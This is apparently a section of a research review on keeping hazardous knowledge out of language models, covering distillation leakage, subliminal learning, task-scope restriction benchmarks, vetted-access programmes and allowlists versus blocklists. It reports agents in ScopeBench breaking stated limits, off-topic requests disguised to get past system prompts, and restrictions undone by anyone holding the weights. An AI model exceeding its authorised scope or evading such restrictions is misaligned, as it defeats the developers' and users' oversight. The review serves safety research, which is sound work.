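Shared shapes cannot explain a leak of facts that have nothing in common. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) had a teacher memorise random facts, then trained students on its soft labels for some of them. In one experiment, the teacher, GPT-2 with an added classifier, memorised 6,000 sequences of three random numbers, each paired at random with one of 1,000 classes. Knowing some of the pairs does not help a student guess the rest, so a student trained without the soft labels should score about 0.1% on unseen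 pairs.

| Share of the facts used to train the student | Accuracy on the other facts |
|---|---|
| 20% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 52.4% |
| 80% | 65.2% |

The leak occurs because a teacher uses the same weights for all its facts. Each soft label gives some information about those weights, and enough soft labels can determine them. In the simplest case, a classifier adds up 1,600 weighted inputs to choose between two classes, and can memorise just over 3,100 random facts. The teacher's raw score on each fact gives one equation in the 1,600 unknown weights, so a student with about 1,600 scores can solve for the weights and recover every remaining fact.

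Leakage depended strongly on temperature. At very low temperatures, soft labels become almost the same as hard labels and carry no extra information about the teacher. Leakage also depended on the small probabilities in the soft labels. Students did badly on a class when Behrens and Zdeborová erased it from every soft label, but less badly when they removed only the examples of that class. A developer might therefore reduce leakage by passing on only the teacher's few most likely tokens.

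These experiments favoured leakage, because the hidden facts had the same form as the visible ones and the student saw a large share of the facts. In a more realistic test, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, found that students inherited very little of what their teacher had memorised. They fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter teacher on a million passages from the web, then distilled it into a 1.4-billion-parameter student on the same passages. They counted a passage as memorised if a model, given 50 tokens of it, reproduced the next 50 exactly.

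The teacher had memorised 1,955 passages that an ordinary model of the student's size had not. The student memorised only 18 of them, or 0.9%, even though all were in its training data. However, the test counted only exact copying, and a student could learn the facts in a passage without learning its wording.

The two studies also support different methods of distillation. Borkar and colleagues found that a student trained on text the teacher generated inherited 2.7 times as many of the teacher's own memorised passages as one trained on the teacher's probabilities. Withholding the probabilities may therefore reduce one kind of leakage but increase the leakage of memorised text.

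### Subliminal learning

In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait of its teacher model from data that has nothing to do with the trait. Alex Cloud and other researchers reported the effect in 2025. They instructed a teacher to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers, and a student trained on those numbers came to name owls as its favourite animal. The effect did not appear when the teacher and student came from different base models, such as GPT-4.1 and a Qwen model.

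A liking for owls is a tendency, but a safety allowlist mostly concerns knowledge and skills. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether skills can pass in the same way. They trained a Qwen model on 50,000 examples to reproduce the outputs of a small random network that turns four whole numbers into four others. The Qwen model then served as the teacher, continuing lists of words and answering general instructions. They removed everything that contained digits or words used in the task, and trained a second copy of the Qwen model on the teacher's probabilities for the rest.

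The student's predictions had an R² of 0.38, compared with 0.92 for the teacher and 0.27 for the best simple linear formula. An R² of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 is the score for always answering with the average. The student had therefore learned part of an arbitrary skill from unrelated text. The effect was weaker for two other random networks. It disappeared when the student trained on the words the teacher chose instead of the teacher's word probabilities, although the student still learned to answer in the right format.

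A skill the student already had in a weak form transferred more easily. The team trained a teacher to count letters and then trained students on its written answers to unrelated instructions. The students' counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 44.1%, or to 59.8% when the team trained only the attention layers of both models. A student of an untrained teacher stayed at 26.6%. Nemotron, a model from another family, gained almost nothing from the same kind of data, scoring 9.5% against 9.3% for its control.

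Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, tested whether scientific knowledge transfers from a teacher model to a student through number sequences. They trained the teacher on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and had it write the sequences. A smaller student model trained on these sequences improved from 26.3% to 29.8% on GPQA. But a student whose teacher had not trained on GPQA reached 28.3%, so the teacher's training on GPQA accounts for at most 1.5 points of the improvement.

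On easier science questions the difference was larger, 56.3% against 47.4%. Some of that difference may reflect skill at answering multiple-choice questions rather than knowledge of science, because the students in *Beyond Owls* picked up an answer format even when they learned nothing else.

Researchers disagree about when subliminal learning occurs. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices instead of the model's original weights, and reports that it disappears when all the weights are trained. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found it after training all the weights of a small model.

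Tang and colleagues also tested whether the teacher and student must share their initial weights. They used 160-million-parameter models and trained the students on number sequences. The table shows how often a student came to favour the teacher's animal more than every control student did, and the typical increase in those cases.

| Teacher and student | Share of runs above every control | Median increase in the animal's probability in those runs |
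|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same order of training data | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Shared initial weights are therefore not necessary, but they make the effect much stronger when the student learns from sampled numbers. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) argues that this is because the student learns to add a particular direction to its activations, and part of that direction is specific to one model.

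When students learned from the teacher's probabilities instead, Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for matching models. The preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. In a version that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, leaving animal names out of the loss sharply reduced the transfer and nearly eliminated it between two models of different sizes. A developer could also leave out words about a hazardous subject, but this would add a blocklist to the allowlist and help only with hazards the developer had named.

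On this evidence, the safest student for retain-only distillation is one with fresh random weights. The Korean and arithmetic experiments do not establish that fresh weights are enough, because the teachers of their fresh students had either unlearned the unwanted skill or never had it, while a retain-only student's teacher may still be good at it. To measure how much unwanted knowledge passes from such a teacher, researchers could use medicine as a proxy domain and train two fresh students on the same approved text, giving only one of them the outputs of a teacher that knows medicine. If that student scored higher on medical questions or relearned medicine faster, by more than its general improvement would explain, the difference would be due to knowledge that the allowlist had failed to keep out.

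## Restricting a finished model to approved tasks or users

A developer can leave a model's knowledge in place and restrict its use, with an allowlist of tasks the model may perform or of people who may use certain abilities. Distillation and pruning, by contrast, are meant to change what the model contains. An allowlist costs far less than training a new model, and the developer can revise it at any time.

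### Training a model to decline everything off-task

A bank that deploys a chatbot wants it to answer questions about banking, not write poetry. The simplest restriction is a system prompt, an instruction that the developer places before every conversation, telling the model to answer only such questions. The developer can also fine-tune the model on examples that pair approved requests with proper answers and other requests with refusals.

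Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, an IBM study, compared six methods on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters:

- a system prompt, which all the other methods also used
- supervised fine-tuning on correct answers and refusals
- direct preference optimisation, favouring answers for approved requests and refusals for others
- a probe that accepts or rejects each request
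- circuit breaking, applied here to requests outside the approved tasks
- fine-tuning followed by circuit breaking.

In one experiment, the team approved six kinds of language task, such as summarising an article or continuing a dialogue. They trained the model to refuse maths problems and questions about the output of a described program. Then they tested it on general requests, such as writing a recipe, and on question answering, neither of which they had approved or trained it to refuse.

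| Method | Approved requests refused | Refused, kinds seen in training | Refused, new kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 10% | 70% | 42% |
| Fine-tuning | 1% | 95% | 28% |
| Preference optimisation | 1% | 100% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breaking | 7% | 100% | 54% |
| Circuit breaking | 10% | 100% | 79% |
| Probe | 19% | 100% | 91% |

The fine-tuned model refused fewer of the new requests than the model with only a system prompt. It had learned something closer to a blocklist of maths and programs than an allowlist of language tasks.

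Yunis and colleagues tested whether more varied examples would help by spreading a fixed 2,048 refused examples over more kinds of task. Circuit breaking did relatively well when the examples covered few kinds, while fine-tuning was much stronger when they covered many. Variety seems to matter more than quantity, since most methods worked with as few as 128 examples.

The team recommends starting with fine-tuning or a probe unless varied examples are hard to get. Circuit breaking was hard to tune, and small changes in the number of training steps could change the results a lot. Fine-tuning also made the model better at the approved tasks, because it trained the model on correct answers to them.

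None of the methods came close to stopping every attempt to get round the restriction. Circuit breaking and the probe resisted these attempts better than the system prompt and fine-tuning, which did badly. Fine-tuning may have done worse than circuit breaking because it changed the model's activations only near the end of a request, whereas circuit breaking changed them throughout.

### Why the allowlist needs examples of what it excludes

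An allowlist on training data only has to describe what to keep, because an untrained model has no abilities. A finished model can already do thousands of things, so fine-tuning has to teach it which tasks to refuse.

Suppose the approved task is judging film reviews and every refusal example in the training data is a maths problem. A model could fit the examples perfectly by refusing everything except film reviews, or by refusing only maths. The model would refuse a recipe request only under the first rule. Adding recipes to the refusal examples eliminates the second rule, but the model could still learn to refuse only maths and recipes. Each new kind of example eliminates some wrong rules, but nobody can collect examples of everything outside the approved task.

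The allowlist therefore depends on a sample of the requests it excludes, and a request unlike any in the sample may get through. This problem is milder than a blocklist's because the refused examples can be harmless requests of every sort. The developer needs a varied sample but does not have to foresee the hazard.

*Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) treats domain restriction as detecting, from the model's internal activations, requests that fall outside the distribution of approved ones. Such a detector could in principle learn from approved requests alone. The developer would still have to decide how unusual a request must be before the model declines it, and would need some excluded requests to test that choice.

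### How often models stay on task

*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tests how well a system prompt keeps a model to its job. It covers 21 assistants, including one for banking and one for scheduling medical appointments. Each assistant's prompt says what it should and should not do and gives examples of refusals, so the test mainly concerns an allowlist. The off-topic questions were harmless exam questions from MMLU. The team asked them plainly, then again after another model had disguised them as requests within the assistant's job.

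| Model | Approved questions answered | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

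The best closed models did well, but most open-weight models answered most of the disguised questions. Answering a disguised question also made later failures more likely. After Llama-3.3 did so as a human-resources assistant, its refusal rate for plain off-topic questions fell from 99.6% to 53.0%.

Adding a reminder after each question to go back to the system prompt raised the share of disguised questions that Llama-3.3 refused from 4.2% to 85.4%, with little loss on approved questions. But the same reminder cut the share of approved questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered from 96.7% to 56.6%.

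Lei and colleagues argue that an assistant that answers a forbidden but harmless question has lost control and may be open to more serious misuse. That may overstate the danger, because a model can answer an off-topic history question and still refuse a hazardous one. The scores measure how well the model keeps to the allowlist, and refusal training may still block some of the requests that the allowlist fails to stop.

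More recent tests involve agents, which are models that use tools to carry out a task over many steps. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 30 tasks in authorised security testing. In every task, the agent could reach its goal only by breaking the stated limits. One task was to check whether an ordinary helpdesk account could read a restricted ticket, without changing who owned any ticket.

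The models kept to the limits in 34.4% to 86.7% of runs. More capable models did not reliably break the limits more often. Claude Opus 4.8 completed more tasks than Claude Sonnet 4.6 when there were no limits (81.1% against 71.1%), but it also kept to the limits far more often (70.0% against 34.4%). Trinity Large Thinking kept to the limits most often, but it completed only 12.2% of the tasks when there were no limits, so it may sometimes have been too weak to get far enough to break them. Stating the limits in a formal document instead of a casual message made no consistent difference.

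These figures probably understate how well the models would behave in ordinary work. The agents had no permitted way to succeed, and the model that judged the runs flagged too many of them. Correcting for its errors raises the range to between 38.1% and 95.6%. The limits were also mostly lists of forbidden actions, so *ScopeBench* is better evidence about blocklists than about allowlists.

Stating the scope worked much better in *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026). Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code made changes outside the scope in 13, 54 and 24 of 128 tasks respectively when it was not stated, and in none when it was. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex, so most of these tasks had a permitted solution. Agents seem to stay within their scope much more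 readily when they can finish the task without leaving it.

### Approving users instead of tasks

The wording of a question often does not show whether the person asking means harm. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes deciding whether to answer based partly on who is asking. Experts would sort sensitive knowledge into categories and set a check for each, such as proof of identity for moderate risks or a professional biosafety certificate for high ones. If a model's answer fell into a category the user was not cleared for, the system could refuse, or log the exchange for review in doubtful cases.

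This arrangement combines the two kinds of list. The categories are a blocklist, because anyone can get an answer that fits none of them. The approved users within each category are an allowlist. The arrangement helps most with requests that a developer would otherwise refuse, because legitimate users can get an answer. It could also hinder people who split a dangerous question into several innocent-looking ones, if those questions fell into a restricted category.

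Wybitul estimates that even a crude rule requiring verification for every query about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries, and that an identity check costs under $2 per user. The paper reports no experiments. Wybitul acknowledges that linking names to questions creates a risk of surveillance, and that researchers in some countries cannot obtain the necessary certificates.

Anthropic and OpenAI now run programmes broadly like this. In June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The two products use the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 passes flagged requests to a weaker model, while Mythos 5 users get the full model's help with cybersecurity.

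Approval can be limited by subject. Anthropic planned a separate programme in which selected biologists would use Fable 5 without its biology and chemistry safeguards but with its cybersecurity safeguards still on. The company also keeps all traffic on these models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes two verification programmes through which organisations can apply for Mythos, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences.

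OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme relies on identity checks. OpenAI announced the programme at the time of GPT-5.3-Codex and also offered an invitation-only tier for security teams that needed more capable or permissive models, though those users still had to follow its usage policies. According to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), the company planned in April to extend access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. It also released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant that is more permissive for vetted users. OpenAI later described different levels of access for GPT-5.5, which give verified defenders more help but still restrict more dangerous requests.

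Vetting can fail if an approved person has bad intentions or someone steals an approved account. A user with access can also pass the model's answers on to people without it.

### Keeping the restricted knowledge in a separate place

A developer could instead give the public a model that lacks the restricted knowledge and give vetted users a full one. Wybitul considers this very robust but impractical if a company has to train and maintain dozens of versions. GRAM, which trains a removable module for each subject, might make this more practical, since a developer could delete different modules from copies of one model.

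Wybitul also suggests a single model with expert modules that switch on when an answer needs them. If an outside program detected that the virology module was on, for example, it would stop the answer unless the user had clearance. An attacker who kept the module off to avoid detection would also lose access to the knowledge in it. To build such a model, the developer would combine gradient routing with UNDO, which damages and repairs an unlearned model, but nobody had tested the combination when the paper appeared.

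The restricted knowledge could also stay outside the model, in the database for trusted users that O'Brien and colleagues proposed. Their open-book test suggests that this could work for facts. It might work less well for a skill such as finding flaws in software, which a model cannot simply look up.

### Token Inoculation

Token Inoculation puts hazardous knowledge behind a marker that only the operator is supposed to set. Lee, Han and Yun introduced it in *Mark, Don't Erase* (July 2026). They train a finished model further in two stages.

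1. A program gives each sentence in a set of biology papers a hazard score, based on how closely its wording resembles laboratory manipulation as opposed to clinical medicine. The model trains on the papers with the marker, a special token, in front of every sentence that scores above a threshold.
2. The team then fine-tunes the model on 2,000 hazardous questions, with the marker placed just before each answer. For 500 of the same questions, it also learns to refuse when the marker is absent.

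The operator never sets the marker in public use, so the model should refuse. This is a blocklist, because the hazard score determines what to restrict and the model answers everything else. An operator could add an allowlist of users by setting the marker only for people it had vetted.

The table gives results for Qwen2.5-14B. The general score is the average score on MMLU questions about biology, virology and subjects outside science. "Refusal training" used the same refusals without the hazardous answers.

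| Version of the model | WMDP biology | General score |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 79.2% | 79.7% |
| Token Inoculation | 17.9% | 74.2% |
| RMU | 22.9% | 72.7% |
| Refusal training | 1.9% | 47.9% |

Refusals count as wrong answers, so Token Inoculation and refusal training score below the 25% expected from guessing. Token Inoculation gave the best balance in all five models tested, but it lowered the general score much more on some models than on others. On Llama 3.1 8B, the general score fell from 71.9% to 56.2%, and the WMDP score was still 30.2%.

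When the team asked for written answers, the Token Inoculation model also mistakenly refused fewer ordinary virology questions than refusal training did (30.1% against 48.2%), though it refused fewer of the WMDP questions too (87.9% against 94.7%). RMU rarely refused and mostly gave wrong answers, which can still be dangerous. At least one of three AI judges found usable hazardous detail in 13.8% of RMU's responses, against 6.9% for Token Inoculation and 3.5% for refusal training.

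Lee, Han and Yun argue that a model refuses more precisely if it retains the knowledge it has to withhold. To test this, they varied the share of correct answers in the second stage from 30% to 100%. Across 24 runs, models that kept more hazardous knowledge tended to refuse more selectively, with a rank correlation of 0.54. The correlation is moderate, but it counts against removing the knowledge, at least for a developer who can keep control of the model.

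The marker works only at the start of the model's own reply, where users cannot write. When the operator put it there, the WMDP score returned to 80.4%. When the marker was typed into the question instead, the model refused 88.8% of WMDP questions, compared with 86.3% without the marker.

The paper acknowledges that keeping the knowledge is a risk if someone gets around the marker. It also calls the hazard score a rough heuristic and recommends using the method alongside other safeguards. It assumes the operator keeps control of the weights.

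### If someone else gets the weights

System prompts, classifiers and identity checks are not part of the weights, so they don't stop someone who runs the model on a private machine. Fine-tuning for a task changes the weights, so its effects remain when the model is copied, but the original knowledge probably remains too, as it does with other refusal training. Yunis and colleagues did not test retraining on their restricted models. The original models are open-weight, so anyone can download the unrestricted versions.

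Token Inoculation may be the easiest of the trained restrictions to reverse, since someone with the weights only has to supply the marker. More refusal training may not prevent this. After a further round designed to resist jailbreaks, the model still scored 43.6% on written WMDP answers when given the marker, about the same as the untreated model's 42.7%.

| Restriction | What the weights contain | What their holder would need to do |
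|---|---|---|
| System prompt, classifiers or user checks | All the knowledge | Run the model without them |
| Fine-tuning for approved tasks | Probably nearly all the knowledge | Retrain the model or get round its refusals |
| Token Inoculation | All the knowledge | Supply the marker |
| Separate models, public version | What the filter missed | Train the model on the subject or supply documents |
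| Separate models, version for vetted users | All the knowledge | Nothing |
| Filtered model with a restricted database | What the filter missed | Obtain the documents elsewhere |

A developer with separate models can release the filtered model's weights and keep the full model on its own servers, though a theft of the full model would still expose all of that model's abilities. Fable and Mythos share one set of weights, so anyone who stole them would have the abilities that Anthropic reserves for vetted users.

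## Do allowlists cover hazards nobody foresaw?

The main argument for allowlists is that they also exclude hazards nobody has thought of yet. It has four premises:

1. No list of hazards is complete.
2. An allowlist excludes what nobody thought to list.
3. A model does not learn what the developer excludes.
4. What the developer approves is safe.

The premise that hazard lists are incomplete is hard to dispute. The others are only partly true, and how true they are depends on the model and on what the developer approves.

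### Default deny in computer security

The argument that allowlists cover unforeseen hazards comes from computer security. In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published eight design principles for protecting information on shared computers. One, which they credited to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser, was "fail-safe defaults": a system should refuse access unless a rule permits it. They reasoned that the designers of a large system will always overlook something, so it is safer to refuse access to whatever they overlook.

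They also argued that people quickly notice errors in a system of permissions, because these tend to shut out someone who should have access, whereas errors in a system of exclusions tend to give access to someone who shouldn't have it and may go unnoticed in normal use.

In *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* (2005), Marcus Ranum, who wrote an early firewall, attacked the practice of trying to list every threat, which he called "enumerating badness". A typical antivirus program of the time recognised about 75,000 viruses, while Ranum had about 30 legitimate programs on his computer. He thought it made more sense to list the 30 and let nothing else run.

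Ranum also describes trying both approaches when searching his firewall's logs for signs of trouble. His first program looked for a list of bad signs. His second discarded the entries he knew to be uninteresting and showed him the rest, which included errors he would never have thought to look for. This is one programmer's recollection, but it is a direct example of the coverage people hope to get from allowlists. Ranum read the leftover entries instead of deleting them. An AI developer could likewise send unjudged documents to reviewers, although a training collection would leave far more to read than a log does.

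### Where programs and knowledge differ

The comparison with computer security works best for a model that has only a few approved tasks. Ranum once persuaded a client with a banking website to divert every request that did not match a complete list of correct web addresses. A bank can write such a list because it designed the website, and it can also define its chatbot's tasks fairly precisely.

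It is much harder to list what a general-purpose model should know. In *Hacking*, a mailing-list reply to Ranum, Quest (2005) described companies that switch on an allowlist in a network they don't fully understand, find that many things stop working, and give up. Ranum said in the same exchange that he had called allowlists better than blocklists, not perfect, and had never claimed they would work for a service provider. The developer of a general-purpose model is in much the same position as a service provider, because it can't know what all its users will need.

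Known viruses outnumbered the legitimate programs on Ranum's computer by 2,500 to one, but hazardous documents seem to be a small minority of training text. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiment, even a deliberately broad word search flagged less than a tenth of the pretraining documents. Describing the hazardous documents therefore probably takes less work than describing everything worth keeping.

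A more basic difference is that programs are discrete and knowledge is not. A computer can check whether a file exactly matches an approved one, and running an approved program does not normally make an unapproved one appear. A single document can teach several subjects, and a model may work out things that no document states. Saltzer and Schroeder recognised a version of this problem, because a person can sometimes deduce protected data from statistics. Suppose ten employees earn $50,000 on average, and the average rises to $51,000 when an eleventh joins. Anyone who sees both averages can calculate the newcomer's salary:

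11 × $51,000 − 10 × $50,000 = $61,000

Mistakes are also harder to notice in a model. A person who can't open a file knows something is wrong, but a model without the relevant knowledge may give a plausible false answer, as the SYNTH model often did on unapproved subjects. Mistakes are harder to correct too, because the developer has to train the model further instead of editing a permission.

### Hazards that people recognised too late

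Text that looks harmless when a developer trains a model can later turn out to be hazardous. In December 2021, security researchers disclosed that a feature of Log4j, a widely used logging tool for Java programs, let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. The feature had existed since 2013, and pages explaining it were ordinary technical documentation. Someone writing a blocklist in 2020 would have had no reason to block those pages.

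Developers had also been distilling models for about a decade before researchers reported subliminal learning in 2025. No earlier blocklist would have included the number sequences that carried a teacher model's preferences.

A hazard can also grow because models improve, which is why O'Brien came to take open-book attacks on filtered models more seriously in 2026.

These cases support the claim that hazard lists are incomplete, but an allowlist would not necessarily have helped. A developer making a model for elementary schools would have left out the Log4j documentation, but one making a programming assistant would almost certainly have approved it along with the documentation for other popular software. A developer who approved a teacher's number sequences would also have let the preferences through.

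### Stray phrases in approved documents

By definition, an allowlist excludes everything the developer has not approved, including hazards nobody foresaw, but only if the developer can enforce the list. Kocur's careful audit still missed some unapproved documents. Even a correctly approved document can contain fragments of an unapproved subject.

In a well-known case, GPT-2 picked up some French from its English training documents, although French was in effect an unapproved subject. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* gives the example of a speaker who admits in English that he is not the cleverest man in the world, then adds "Je ne suis pas un imbecile". The model learned enough from phrases like this that people could get some French out of it with a suitable prompt.

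GPT-2's training data contained small pieces of French, so the model did not have to infer French from English. The case shows how little text a model may need, and that approving whole documents can be too coarse. A developer could approve individual sentences or tokens instead, but would then have to judge far more items. Stray phrases matter less for subjects that people rarely mention in passing, such as laboratory protocols, which English writers quote much less often than French.

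### Inferring a hidden fact from scattered hints

Even a perfectly enforced allowlist would not guarantee a model's ignorance if the model could infer the missing facts. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can infer a fact when its training data contains only indirect evidence for it. They call this ability inductive out-of-context reasoning, where "out-of-context" means that the evidence is in the training data, not in the prompt.

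In one experiment, researchers replaced the names of five cities, including Paris, with labels such as "City 50337". They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 25,225 statements about the distance or direction between a hidden city and a known one. Every known city was at least 2,000 kilometres from the hidden one, and the researchers added noise to the distances so that the model could not match them to figures it had memorised.

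A statement that the hidden city is 5,000 kilometres from a known city only places the hidden city somewhere on a circle around the known one. But three such circles usually meet at one point, so the statements together identify the hidden city.

The team then asked the models what "City 50337" was, without showing them any of the statements or letting them reason in writing. On average across the hidden cities, the models gave the right name 56% of the time. They also assigned a probability of 57% to the correct local food when the other options came from neighbouring countries. To answer the food question, a model had to identify the place and then use what it already knew about it.

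Other tasks tested different kinds of hints:

- **Coins.** The models saw only the results of individual coin flips. It takes at least 122 flips to tell a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that does so 80% of the time with 90% confidence. From the probabilities the models gave, the researchers could tell which coin a model had trained on for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models, although the models' answers were often wrong.
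- **Functions.** The models saw pairs of numbers produced by hidden formulas such as x + 14. They could often write out a simple formula and calculate an input from an output, but struggled with more complicated formulas. When they had to apply two hidden formulas in succession, they beat the baseline by only 6%.
- **Mixtures.** Each model saw the results of two formulas without any labels to tell them apart. It identified the pair more often than chance would predict, but still performed poorly.

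GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the team gave both models. Fine-tuning on the hints also worked better than putting up to 200 of them in the prompt. A developer who tests for this problem by putting hints in a finished model's prompt may therefore underestimate what a model can infer during training.

The tasks were easier than recovering a real hazardous fact would be. The fine-tuning data contained only relevant hints, and in most tasks a label marked what the model had to work out. In ordinary training data, the hints would be mixed in with billions of unrelated sentences. Treutlein and colleagues thought that the models of the time were unlikely to manage the more complex reasoning a safety-relevant case would require.

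The city experiment imitates a thorough blocklist, which removes every direct statement of a fact but leaves the indirect evidence. It tests an allowlist less directly, because GPT-3.5 had already learned where Paris was and what people eat there, and the team hid only the connection between Paris and a label. A model trained without any text about Paris might work out the coordinates, but it could not attach a name or a cuisine to them. An allowlist can therefore make inference harder by leaving out the background knowledge as well as the fact, though it offers less protection if that knowledge belongs to an approved subject.

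### Newer models combine more facts

Most later studies test the related ability to combine known facts without writing down the intermediate steps. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, gives an example of what researchers call a two-hop question: "Who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born?" The model has to recall that Swift was born in 1989 and that Camilo José Cela won that year's prize.

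*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) used invented facts so that a model could not have memorised the answers. After fine-tuning, models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o failed to combine two invented facts, but could combine an invented fact with one from pretraining. The models in the Paris experiment also connected something new to something they already knew. A stray hazardous fact may therefore be more useful to a model with broad background knowledge than to one that knows little else about the subject.

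Stronger models are much better at such questions. Ryan Greenblatt wrote a set of them for *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, a post from around the start of 2026, and required the models to answer immediately:

| Model | Two-hop questions correct | Three-hop questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

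No model did much better than chance on four-hop questions. The results for Claude and Gemini come from prompts that ended with the numbers from 1 to 300, which gave the models more computation but no more information. Without the numbers, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% and 18%. Greenblatt could not switch off that model's written reasoning, so he counted any response that contained it as wrong. He acknowledges a small chance that some of its reasoning was hidden from him, which would make the scores too high.

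Evans considers these results a notable update on earlier work. They suggest that the weaknesses found in 2024 are a poor guide to what current models can do with the facts a filter leaves in. However, they do not show a model recovering an excluded fact, because the models already knew every fact they needed.

*Physics of Language Models* (2026) found very little of this ability in smaller models, the largest of which had 8 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens. The test had seven short sentences: three people's birth years, three statements that someone was born in the same year as another person, and a question about a birth year. Even with all the facts in the prompt, no model reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing. The paper notes that larger models with more training may do better, and Greenblatt's results suggest that they do.

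Most of the filtering experiments, including *Deep Ignorance*, used models of this size or smaller. If small models can barely combine two facts they are given, their ignorance after filtering is weak evidence about how well a frontier model could fill the same gaps.

Models can also infer a tendency nobody has described to them. According to *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), earlier work by Betley and colleagues found that a model trained to behave in a certain way could describe that behaviour when asked.

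None of these tests let the model reason in writing, though doing so would make long chains of inference much easier. *REDaCT* (2026), a paper on unlearning in reasoning models, therefore requires that a model's written reasoning also not reveal or reconstruct the forgotten information.

Besides inferring excluded knowledge, a model can get it from a user who puts the missing document in the prompt. A distilled student model may also learn unapproved facts from its teacher's output probabilities.

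### Harm from approved material

Developers usually approve a subject because it is useful, which does not make it safe. A model for vaccine researchers needs training data on virology. If its allowlist includes virology papers, it will also admit anything in them that could help someone cause harm, whether or not the developer foresaw the danger.

Documents that are harmless individually can also be harmful in combination. With medicine as the proxy domain, suppose a developer wants a school model not to know drug doses, and approves three documents:

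- a maths exercise about a cough syrup that contains 5 milligrams of a drug per millilitre
- a recipe book that gives the volume of a teaspoon as 5 millilitres
- a story in which a child with a cough takes two teaspoons of the same syrup.

None of the documents gives the dose in milligrams, but a model can calculate it as 2 × 5 × 5 = 50. A reviewer who read them one at a time would have little reason to reject any. Reviewing combinations soon becomes impossible, because a list of only 300 approved documents contains 44,850 pairs and about 4.5 million sets of three.

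Barez and colleagues warn that a model may rebuild an unlearned capability from harmless knowledge. This applies to allowlists too, since that knowledge would be on the approved list. A narrow allowlist would leave the model with less knowledge to combine, but nobody has measured how much this helps.

A developer could test the finished model for dangerous combinations, but would first have to think of them. An allowlist therefore has the same weakness as a blocklist when the harm comes from approved material.

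### A worked example

A hypothetical example shows how much depends on which subjects are approved. Suppose a training collection contains 1,000 documents on a known hazard and 200 on an unforeseen one. A blocklist catches 98% of the documents on the known hazard and, by luck, 5% of those on the unforeseen one, so 20 and 190 get through. An allowlist wrongly admits 1% of the documents on the known hazard and 2% of those on the unforeseen one, so 10 and 4 get through.

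| | Known hazard | Unforeseen hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Documents in the collection | 1,000 | 200 |
| Left in by the blocklist | 20 | 190 |
| Left in by the allowlist | 10 | 4 |
| Left in by the allowlist if the unforeseen hazard looks like approved science | 10 | 140 |

The allowlist removes nearly all the unforeseen material when it lies outside the approved subjects. If the material looks like approved science and the allowlist admits 70% of it, 140 documents remain. The allowlist then removes 50 more documents than the blocklist, down from 186 more.

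If there are N documents on an unforeseen hazard, a blocklist that catches a share c of them leaves N × (1 − c), and an allowlist that admits a share a leaves N × a. The allowlist leaves fewer whenever a is less than 1 − c. If the blocklist catches 5%, for example, the allowlist leaves fewer as long as it admits less than 95%. But if a broader blocklist caught 40% of 200 documents, it would leave 120, fewer than the 140 left by the allowlist of approved science.

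The number of documents is only a rough guide to what a model learns. TypewriterLM apparently learned a post-cutoff fact from a single misdated volume, so a model could learn a hazardous fact from four documents. For the same reason, a model trained on 140 documents about a subject may learn almost as much about it as one trained on 190.

Allowlists cover unforeseen hazards best when the model is narrow. An allowlist of elementary-school text leaves out most of the topics where a new technical hazard might appear, while an allowlist for a general scientific assistant has to include many of them.

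### How far a broad blocklist reaches

Supporters of blocklists can reply that a catch rate of 5% is too pessimistic, because a blocklist does not have to name every hazard. In the experiments on protein models, the broadest filter removed all viral proteins. It would also exclude the proteins of a newly discovered virus once biologists had classified it as a virus. A paper on an unfamiliar biological hazard would probably contain enough of the listed terms for the *Deep Ignorance* word search to flag it.

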